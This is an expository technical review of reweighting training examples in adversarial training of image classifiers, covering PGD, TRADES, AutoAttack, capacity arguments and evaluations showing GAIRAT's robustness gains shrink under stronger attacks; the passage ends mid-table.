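# Reweighting training examples in adversarial training: effects on clean and robust accuracy

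## Adversarial training, its cost in clean accuracy, and where sample weights enter

Adversarial training is a method of training neural networks so that small changes to an input, designed to cause mistakes, do not change the network's answer. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". The method works, but a network trained this way makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than the same network trained normally.

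One family of proposals for improving the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy changes the training loss, the number that training minimizes. Normally every training image counts equally towards this loss. A reweighting method multiplies each image's loss by a separate factor, the sample weight, before averaging, so that some images influence the network more than others. Most of these methods date from 2019 to 2023, and they differ, sometimes to the point of contradiction, on which images should get small weights.

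### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input changed within a small fixed limit so that the model misclassifies it. This limit, called the perturbation radius and written ε, is the most an attacker may change any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each by at most 8, a change people rarely notice.

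Such changes are easy to find. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. Training normally uses the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. The attack uses the gradient with respect to x, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. In one test, a maxout network, a design of the time, misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

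Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attack into the training goal:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the change δ, within the radius, that makes the loss on a picture as large as possible. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to reduce the average of this worst-case loss. In practice, training alternates between the two. Each picture in a batch is attacked, the network is updated on the attacked versions, and the next batch's attacks are computed against the updated network. This is standard adversarial training (AT), which weights all examples equally.

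A training step on the attacked image may not reduce the worst-case loss, because updating the network can change which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem guarantees a reduction if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

### PGD, step by step

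Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

PGD starts from a random point within ε of the original picture. At each step it computes the gradient at the current point and moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range.

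Suppose a colour value is 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, so the permitted range is 92 to 108. If the random start is 97 and the gradient stays positive, five steps raise the value to 107. The sixth would take it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed too, the value starts to fall. This ability to change direction is PGD's advantage over a single large step.

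Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2/255. The common setting since then is ten steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255, enough to cross the full permitted range. Papers write the number of steps after the attack's name, so PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps. Each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training is often ten times slower than normal training.

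### Two kinds of accuracy, and why the attack matters

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack needs to be named because it can miss harmful changes. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack overstates it.

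Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that PGD can badly overestimate the robustness of other networks, partly because of its fixed step size and partly because of the cross-entropy loss.

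The cross-entropy loss can mislead PGD when the network's scores are very large. The network produces a raw score for each class, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, p is 0.88 and the factor is 0.12. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the network's decisions unchanged but reduces the factor to about two in a billion. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can still follow a tiny gradient, but if the scores are large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its loss gives the attack poor directions.

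Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- the same attack aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The network from Mądry's group lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% accuracy against the first attack alone but 40.22% against all four. A reweighting method that gains five points under PGD may therefore be no more robust, so AutoAttack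 accuracy is the score to look for.

### What robustness costs

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, compared normal and adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eleven points, from 94.21% to 83.20%, but raised accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack from 0% to 42.36%.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk since then but remains. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. More than half of the comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one, but the gap was about the same, 7.92 points, for the exact matches alone. The most robust model had 93.6%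 clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may lag behind the best current work. Still, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes the trade-off as hard to handle and cites two explanations from earlier research. The first is that accuracy and robustness conflict inherently on some data distributions. The second is that networks learn features that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can overturn, and a robust network has to do without them.

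### TRADES and the trade-off curve

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the conflict explicit by writing the robust error as the sum of a natural error and a boundary error. The natural error covers pictures the network misclassifies without any attack, and the boundary error covers pictures it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

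Their toy example shows how much clean and robust accuracy can conflict. Stripes of width ε along a line alternate between two classes. The classifier with the best clean accuracy labels every point correctly, but every point lies within ε of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has 50% error on both clean and attacked points.

The training loss that they proposed, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. In the form that *SORA* (2026) and many other papers use, it is

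$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. The second is a penalty for predictions that differ between the clean picture and its attacked version, whatever the correct label is. The factor 1/λ, often written β, sets the exchange rate, and 6 is the usual choice on CIFAR-10.

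Zhang and colleagues varied that factor on a ResNet-18 and tested with PGD-20. At 0.1 the network had 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy; at 1 it had 87.01% and 44.68%; at 5, 81.72% and 50.64%. The first increase added 18 points of robust accuracy and lost about four of clean accuracy, while the second added only six and lost about five. These results are a useful baseline for reweighting, because a weighting rule that raises clean accuracy and loses robustness at the same rate does no better than lowering this factor.

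### Robust overfitting

In normal training, training for longer usually helps or at least does no harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on test pictures, an effect called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training pictures kept rising.

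The simplest remedy is to stop early or keep the best network saved during training. With that alone, standard AT reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the PGD-20 test from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent improvements on AT. A reweighting method that beats AT at the end of training may likewise have only delayed the drop in robust accuracy, so a fair comparison uses the best network from each method.

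### Where the weights enter

Reweighting leaves the attack alone and changes the averaging. Write x̃ᵢ for the attacked version of training picture i. The general weighted objective, as *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) sets it out, is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,L(\theta,\tilde x_i,y_i),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i = 1$$

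When every ωᵢ equals 1, this is standard AT. A weight of 0 drops the picture from the update. The first condition rules out negative weights because they would reward mistakes. The second keeps the overall scale fixed, since doubling every weight would only double the size of the training step. In practice, the program computes raw weights for each batch and rescales them to average 1.

Suppose a batch has four pictures, A to D, with adversarial losses of 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0. The network gives the correct class a probability p of 0.82 on picture A, which is safe, and only 0.14 on picture D, which is hard. Each picture's effect on the score of its correct class depends on its weight times the factor 1 − p introduced earlier.

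| Picture | Loss | 1 − p | Share of pull, all weights 1 | Share, weights 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | Share, weights 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.18 | 8.3% | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.45 | 20.5% | 13.6% | 31.2% |
| C | 1.2 | 0.70 | 31.8% | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| D | 2.0 | 0.86 | 39.4% | 52.1% | 19.9% |

Equal weights don't mean equal influence: D already pulls almost five times as hard as A. Small weights on the safe pictures sharpen that tilt until D supplies more than half of the update. Small weights on the hard ones nearly flatten it. The total pull changes too, up by about a fifth in the first case and down by about a fifth in the second, even though the weights average 1 both times. (The real update also depends on how the four gradients line up across millions of parameters, which no table of losses can show.)

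### Small weights for safe examples, or for hard ones?

The two right-hand columns of the table roughly correspond to the two sides of the dispute. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* gives small weights to safe examples, those far from the decision boundary, on the grounds that a network has limited capacity and these examples do little to refine the boundary. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, also give safe examples small weights but measure safety differently.

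Balaji and colleagues argue the opposite. They point out that some training pictures of a bird are within 8/255 of pictures that are really of a deer. Training the network to predict "bird" throughout that region guarantees mistakes on deer later. They shrink ε for each such picture, but the same reasoning supports giving it a smaller weight.

A recent experiment suggests that both sides may overrate how much these pictures matter for robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) singled out the CIFAR-10 training pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 could make it misclassify. Training on those pictures with much weaker attacks, or none, left robust accuracy almost unchanged, and the weaker attacks improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the remaining pictures badly damaged robustness. This favours putting less emphasis on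 pictures near the boundary if clean accuracy is the aim. But the experiment varied attack strength, not sample weight, and it left out the hardest pictures, which the network already got wrong.

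## Do networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example?

One argument for giving safe examples less weight depends on the claim that adversarially trained networks run short of capacity. A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, and it grows with the number of parameters. When capacity is scarce, using more of it to fit safe examples leaves less for examples near the decision boundary. Small weights need another justification if the network has plenty of capacity for both.

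### Why robustness might use up capacity

The argument that networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example comes from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT). In normal training, a network such as ResNet-18 has more than enough capacity to fit every training image, but adversarial training requires the correct answer throughout a neighbourhood of radius ε around each image. GAIRAT gives the size of that neighbourhood as (1 + ε)^d, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072, and the size is about 10^41 at ε = 8/255 and 10^81 at ε = 16/255. GAIRAT concludes that smoothing the network's predictions over all these neighbourhoods takes a great deal of capacity.

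The volume of the neighbourhoods is a poor guide to how much capacity a network needs to fit them, though. If two classes form well-separated clusters, a single flat boundary correctly classifies every point in every neighbourhood, in any number of dimensions. The network needs more capacity where neighbourhoods of different classes nearly touch, because the boundary has to bend to pass between them. Experiments are needed to determine how much capacity this takes on real images.

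### Training error after 100 epochs

The GAIRAT experiments measured adversarial training error, the share of training pictures that PGD-10 could still make the network misclassify. The experiments used networks of several sizes, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 100 epochs (passes through the training set), with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 30 and 60. The networks hardly reached zero error, and a large increase in parameters reduced the error by only a small constant factor.

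They then used only ResNet-18 and varied ε from 1/255 to 16/255. Even slight increases in ε raised the adversarial training error considerably. At 16/255, the network had trouble reaching zero error on the unmodified training images, which normal training fits easily.

Fitting adversarial examples gets harder as ε grows, but the experiments don't show why. The network may be too small to represent a solution, or training may need longer to find one. According to the paper, near-zero error takes either a large number of parameters or enough epochs. A run that stops at 100 epochs can't show whether the network is unable to fit the data or needs more training.

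### Networks that fit almost everything

Networks trained for longer fit the adversarial examples much better. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained two networks for 200 epochs at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. On the training images, ResNet-18 reached over 99% clean and 85% robust accuracy, while WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network, reached 100% and 99%. Both did about equally badly on test images, where ResNet-18 had 57% clean and 22% robust accuracy and WideResNet-28-10 had 59% and 24%.

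Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that a wide ResNet fully fitted the training set under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a WideResNet-28-10 with standard AT and with TRADES, and both methods reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images.

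Dong and colleagues then made the task much harder by replacing every label with a random one. Two similar pictures of cats might now carry the labels "truck" and "frog", so no general pattern helps, and the network has to memorise each picture along with its neighbourhood. That calls for a far more complicated boundary than the true labels do. TRADES still fitted nearly all of it:

| Labels | Regularisation | Clean, training | Robust, training | Clean, test | Robust, test |
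|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| True | Random crops and flips, weight decay | 99.50% | 97.28% | 84.26% | 49.16% |
| Random | None | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |
| Random | Random crops and flips, weight decay | 99.25% | 69.62% | 9.67% | 0.24% |

Weight decay penalises large parameters, and random crops and flips give the network a slightly different version of each picture every epoch. These measures seem to limit a network's ability to memorise meaningless labels, since robust training accuracy in the last row is 30 points lower than without them. Dong and colleagues, however, judged that such measures don't significantly affect the ability to memorise. With true labels, the measures lower robust training accuracy by only about two points.

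These training accuracies come from PGD with ten or twenty steps, and a stronger attack might lower them. But the GAIRAT experiments also used PGD-10, so the choice of attack is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

### Dataset, training time or network size?

The dataset probably doesn't explain the better fit on CIFAR-100. If anything, CIFAR-100 should be harder to fit than CIFAR-10, because it has ten times as many classes and, by Xu and colleagues' measure, over 40% of its training images are atypical, compared with a little over 10% for CIFAR-10.

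Training time and network size are better candidates. Xu and colleagues trained for twice as many epochs and kept the learning rate high until epoch 150. PGD still fooled ResNet-18 on about 15% of its training images, so stopping early doesn't fully explain the leftover error in the GAIRAT experiments. In the larger network the figure was about 1%, a much bigger improvement than the "small constant factor" on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 may well lack capacity, at least for the training time that researchers usually allow. But the main results for GAIRAT come from a WideResNet-32-10, which is close in size to the networks that fit nearly everything, so limited capacity is a weak explanation for the gains there.

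The effect of ε also has a rival explanation. TRADES could fit random labels, but standard AT could not. Dong and colleagues tried standard AT with two larger networks, WideResNet-34-20 and WideResNet-70-16, and neither helped. Standard AT could fit the random labels when they reduced ε to 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

They traced the failure to unstable gradients. Each update can change which attack is worst, so the direction of training can jump from one step to the next. Their bound on how much the gradient can differ between two nearby parameter settings contains the term 2εK, where K measures how quickly the gradient changes with the input, so a larger ε allows a larger jump. TRADES suffers less because it learns the clean images first.

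To check this, they started standard AT on the clean loss and gradually shifted it to the adversarial loss. The network then fitted the random labels, so it had been large enough before, and the earlier training had failed to find the solution.

TRADES could fit random labels even at 16/255, the largest ε in the GAIRAT experiments. At 32/255, neither method came close to 100% robust training accuracy, even with true labels, and Dong and colleagues again attributed this to unstable gradients. Training error that rises with ε is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks capacity.

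### Why a good fit doesn't carry over to new pictures

Schmidt and colleagues blamed a shortage of data. In their simplest model, the two classes are clouds of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and each coordinate of a point has random noise of size σ, which grows as d^(1/4). A classifier can estimate θ from a single example and still misclassify at most 1% of clean points, because the noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up all the coordinates.

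An attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε raises the number of examples needed. Suppose the classifier averages n examples. Its score for a clean point is about d, and its estimate of each coordinate is off by about σ/√n. When this error is large, the attacker can subtract roughly εdσ/√n from the score by pushing each coordinate against the classifier's weight on it. The attack fails only if εσ/√n is below about 1, so n has to be at least about ε²σ², which grows as ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better than this, so in this setting a larger model can't make up for too few examples.

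Another possibility is that robustness on new images requires a much larger network than fitting the training set does. According to *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), on the order of Nd parameters are enough to fit N examples of dimension d robustly, and at least √(Nd) are necessary in the worst case. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 154 million and 12,000. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, which falls between them, so the bounds don't settle whether it can fit the training set robustly. For robustness on new inputs, the necessary number of parameters can grow exponentially with d, or with the number of dimensions in which the data vary if that is smaller. If this explanation is right, networks do lack capacity, but reweighting training examples could hardly make up for an exponential shortage.

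*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) shows that the number of parameters needed for robust fitting depends on ρ, the ratio of the perturbation radius to half the smallest distance between two training examples with different labels. When ρ is tiny, robust fitting takes about as many parameters as ordinary fitting. For larger ρ, the number proved sufficient grows as ρ⁴, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 16. The paper also constructs a dataset for which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² times the smaller of N − 1 and d units. With CIFAR-10's dimensions and ρ = 0.5, that is 768 units. *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) finds a similar trade-off between a network's width and the radius it can protect. So the GAIRAT paper was right that a larger ε can demand more capacity. These results are about worst-case datasets,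 though, and the fitting experiments suggest that a wide network can robustly fit CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Capacity and data may also partly substitute for each other. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested this on models that learn an artificial task from examples in their input, without changing their parameters. Attacks raised the number of examples the models needed, but by less for larger models. This result may not carry over to image classifiers, although Rice and colleagues found that doubling the width of a WideResNet raised its final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 51.2%.

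### Freeing capacity or preventing memorisation

Giving safe images a small weight could free capacity for harder ones. Hard or atypical images could also be given a small weight, to stop the network from memorising something that makes its answers on other images worse.

To tell whether a reweighting method frees capacity or prevents harmful memorisation, researchers would need to measure training error on the hard images separately and repeat the test in networks of different sizes. If the method frees capacity, the network should fit the hard images better, and the benefit should fade once the network is wide enough to fit every image without reweighting. If it prevents harmful memorisation, the network should fit the hard images worse while test accuracy improves, and the improvement should persist in wide networks, which can memorise more.

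The published result for GAIRAT is ambiguous. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it ended with a higher adversarial training error than standard AT but a lower adversarial test error. This is consistent with less memorisation, but the training error is averaged over all images and GAIRAT gives safe images small weights, so errors on those may have risen while errors on hard images fell.

The paper's explanation of this result depends little on capacity. As training goes on, more and more pictures become safe, and the rest have little influence on each update. If 90 pictures are like picture A in the earlier batch example, with a pull of 0.18 each, and 10 are like picture D, with a pull of 0.86 each, the safe pictures supply 65% of the total pull. Giving the safe pictures smaller weights would correct this in a network of any size.

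Robust overfitting is also hard to explain by a lack of capacity, since small networks should then overfit most. In the GAIRAT experiments, a small network with six convolutional layers overfitted less than ResNet-18. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their network, the fall from its best to its final robust accuracy shrank only from 8.2 points to 7.0.

The two jobs can even conflict. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes earlier evidence that the training pictures that normal training fits but adversarial training doesn't are more atypical than average. Capacity freed from safe pictures may therefore go towards memorising atypical ones. Xu and colleagues found that leaving atypical pictures out of training improved accuracy on typical test pictures, and reported the same pattern for WideResNet-28-10. That network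 could fit nearly all the atypical pictures, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain the improvement.

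## Weighting by how many attack steps an example survives

GAIRAT weights each training picture by the number of PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify it. This number stands in for the picture's distance from the decision boundary, which takes a lot of computation to measure in 3,072 dimensions. Pictures that the network misclassifies after a few steps get large weights, and safer ones that it still classifies correctly after many steps get weights close to zero.

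In the original tests, this weighting raised robust accuracy under PGD by almost six points. But networks trained this way were less robust under AutoAttack than networks trained with equal weights.

### Counting the steps

*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* calls the step count κ (kappa). The program checks the network's answer before each PGD step, starting with the unmodified image, and adds one to κ whenever the answer is right. If the network misclassifies the clean image, κ is 0. If it first misclassifies the image after the third step, κ is 3. Training uses K = 10 steps, so κ = 10 covers both images that are first misclassified after the tenth step and images that are never misclassified. Counting adds almost no computation because PGD already runs the network at every step.

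The paper treats κ times the step size as an estimate of the distance to the boundary, but this can only hold for the first few steps. With steps of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255, a colour value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection holds it there. By this estimate, a picture with κ = 7 would be 14/255 from the boundary, which is outside the region PGD may search. Beyond about four steps, κ measures how many steps PGD needs to find a harmful change, which depends on the attack as well as on the picture.

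### From step count to weight

The weight of a picture is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 1. λ sets where the weights start to fall. A very large λ gives every picture a weight of 1, as in standard AT, and a smaller λ leaves fewer pictures with a large weight. The program then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.

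With λ = 0 and K = 10, the expression inside tanh is 5 − κ. The table covers a batch of four pictures with κ of 0, 3, 7 and 10. The last two columns give the shares under two gentler rules the paper also tried, a sigmoid with half the slope and the straight line 1 − κ/(K + 1).

| κ | Weight before normalising | Share of the batch | Share, sigmoid rule | Share, linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 50.0% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
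| 3 | 0.98201 | 49.1% | 44.0% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 0.01799 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002% | 0.3% | 4.2% |

The tanh rule is nearly all-or-nothing. Two of the four pictures receive 99% of the weight, and the picture with κ = 0 gets about 22,000 times as much as the one with κ = 10. PGD breaks the picture with κ = 7 within the ten steps, yet that picture has almost no effect on the update. Of the three rules, tanh gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20, and it lowered clean accuracy by about as much as the other two.

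In the earlier example of 90 safe pictures and ten hard ones, the safe pictures supplied 65% of the total pull under equal weights. If the safe ones have κ = 10 and the hard ones κ = 3, the safe share drops below 0.01%. The network then practically stops training on nine-tenths of the batch, which goes far beyond correcting an imbalance.

Because the weights are normalised within each batch, a picture's influence depends on which other pictures are drawn with it. In a batch where every picture has κ = 10, the division restores equal weights, so each safe picture counts fully again.

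The largest weights go to pictures that the network misclassifies without any attack. The paper mentions that one could discard such pictures as outliers if they lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, but it sets outliers aside and gives all misclassified pictures a large weight. A mislabelled picture therefore keeps the top weight as long as the network's prediction differs from its label.

### The burn-in period

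Early in training, the boundary is still in the wrong place, so κ is a poor guide to which pictures matter. GAIRAT therefore keeps every weight at 1 during an initial burn-in period. In the main experiments with a WideResNet-32-10, this lasted 60 of the 120 epochs, so reweighting began at the first cut in the learning rate. Reweighting also has the most to act on then, because in standard AT the number of safe pictures jumps at that cut. The burn-in for the ResNet-18 runs lasted 30 of 100 epochs.

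A shorter burn-in gave higher accuracy under PGD-20 and slightly lower clean accuracy, while a longer one gave a small gain under PGD-20 without lowering clean accuracy. Lowering λ had much the same effect as shortening the burn-in.

### The blocking effect

Cross-entropy already gives hard pictures more influence than safe ones, but the paper justifies adding weights by what it calls the blocking effect. In normal training, a large loss is a good sign that a picture is near the boundary or beyond it. Adversarial training uses the inputs that maximise the loss, so the network learns to prevent large losses, and the size of the loss becomes a poorer guide to which pictures matter.

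The step count adds information that the final loss leaves out. Suppose two images are both misclassified with the same cross-entropy loss after ten attack steps, but one crossed the decision boundary on the second step and the other on the ninth. GAIRAT gives the first about 3,000 times the weight of the second.

This shows that κ and the loss can disagree, but it doesn't show that κ is the better guide. The experiments compared whole training runs with and without weights, so they can't show how much of any gain comes from undoing the blocking effect.

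### The original results

The main test used a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, with five training runs per method. PGD+ is a longer attack with 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

| Network saved | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | AT | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% |
| Best | GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% |
| Last | AT | 86.62% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| Last | GAIRAT | 85.49% | 53.76% | 50.32% |

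At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT gained 5.85 points of robust accuracy under PGD-20 and lost only 1.17 points of clean accuracy, which narrowed the gap between the two from 35 points to 28. This was a far better tradeoff than that of TRADES, which lost about five points of clean accuracy to gain its last six points of robust accuracy. Combining GAIRAT with friendly adversarial training, which trains on weaker attacks, improved both clean and robust accuracy over AT, and the paper conjectured that accuracy and robustness need not conflict.

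Some of the paper's own results should have prompted caution. At the best checkpoint, moving from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for AT and 2.2 for GAIRAT. At the last checkpoint, the drop was still 0.7 points for AT but 3.4 for GAIRAT. The evidence that GAIRAT reduces robust overfitting also weakens under PGD+, where both methods lost a little over five points between the best and last checkpoints. The best checkpoint was also chosen for having the highest PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, which favours a network that happens to do well against that attack.

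An appendix reports a larger drop under the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which replaces cross-entropy with the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score. The accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks fell to around 40%. The paper says AT's accuracy fell too and attributes this to a mismatch between training on PGD and testing on CW, but later tests did not find such a fall for AT.

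### The logit-scaling test

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, made one change to PGD. During the attack, they multiplied the network's logits (raw class scores) by a constant α before the softmax. As in the earlier two-class example, this changes only the directions that PGD follows, not the network's decisions.

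With α = 10, GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89% under PGD-20 and from 50.32% to 43.27% under PGD+. More steps would not have exposed the drop of almost ten points under PGD-20. The GAIRAT paper reports that accuracy levelled off in PGD runs of up to 100 steps, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very small steps barely lowered it. Levelling off shows only that PGD has stopped increasing the particular loss it was set to maximize.

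The comparison with other methods is less certain. The unscaled figures come from the original papers, while the scaled attacks ran on a GAIRAT network that Hitaj and colleagues retrained and on public networks for AT and friendly adversarial training. Those public networks may not be the ones that produced the published 46.73% for AT and 46.79% for friendly training. So comparing GAIRAT's 43.89% with AT's 46.73% doesn't by itself show that AT is more robust.

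A test that varied α from 0.01 to 100 avoids this problem because it compares each network with itself. The AT and friendly networks were least robust at α = 1, the ordinary attack, and scaling up made the attack find fewer mistakes. GAIRAT was least robust at α = 10.

### Why the scale of the scores matters

Croce and Hein give the gradient that PGD follows when it uses cross-entropy. With z for the scores, p for the probabilities and y for the correct class, it is

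$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The first term pushes the correct class's score down, and the second pushes each wrong class's score up in proportion to that class's probability. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes every probability in the formula, while adding a constant to them has no effect.

Very large scores cause the rounding problem described earlier, and dividing them fixes it. Hitaj and colleagues cite this problem, but they multiplied GAIRAT's scores, which would make rounding errors worse. Jain and Dutta, in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, describe GAIRAT's scores as too large and in need of scaling down, but the test they cite suggests that the scores are too small.

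Small scores cause a different problem. With ten classes, suppose the correct class has a score of 1, its closest rival 0.8 and the other eight 0. Softmax gives the rival a probability of 17% and the other eight classes 62% between them, so only 22% of the upward push on wrong classes goes to the rival, the one class that could easily overtake the correct one. Multiplying the scores by ten raises the rival's share to 99.7%. PGD then works almost entirely on the gap between the correct class and the rival, much as the CW attack does.

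If this is what happened, scaled PGD and attacks built on that gap should give similar results, and they do. Later tests of wide GAIRAT networks found about 45% accuracy under CW and 46% under AutoAttack's scale-free loss, close to the 43–44% that Hitaj and colleagues measured.

### GAIRAT under AutoAttack

Hitaj and colleagues suspected that GAIRAT would fail AutoAttack but did not run the test. Three other groups soon ran it. Wang and colleagues (2021) compared GAIRAT with their own method, which weights images by probabilistic margins. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested GAIRAT while developing a fix in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. Yang, Kong and Kim (2022) compared it with a new version of TRADES in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*. All figures below are for CIFAR-10.

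| Tested by | Network | AT, PGD | GAIRAT, PGD | AT, AutoAttack | GAIRAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10 | 49.43% | 58.74% | 48.46% | 40.30% |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.91% | 54.81% | 44.90% | 33.35% |
| Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 51.16% | 56.29% | 48.57% | 32.57% |
| Yang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 57.50% | 67.27% | 53.98% | 46.41% |
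| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 53.48% | 64.89% | 49.30% | 41.35% |

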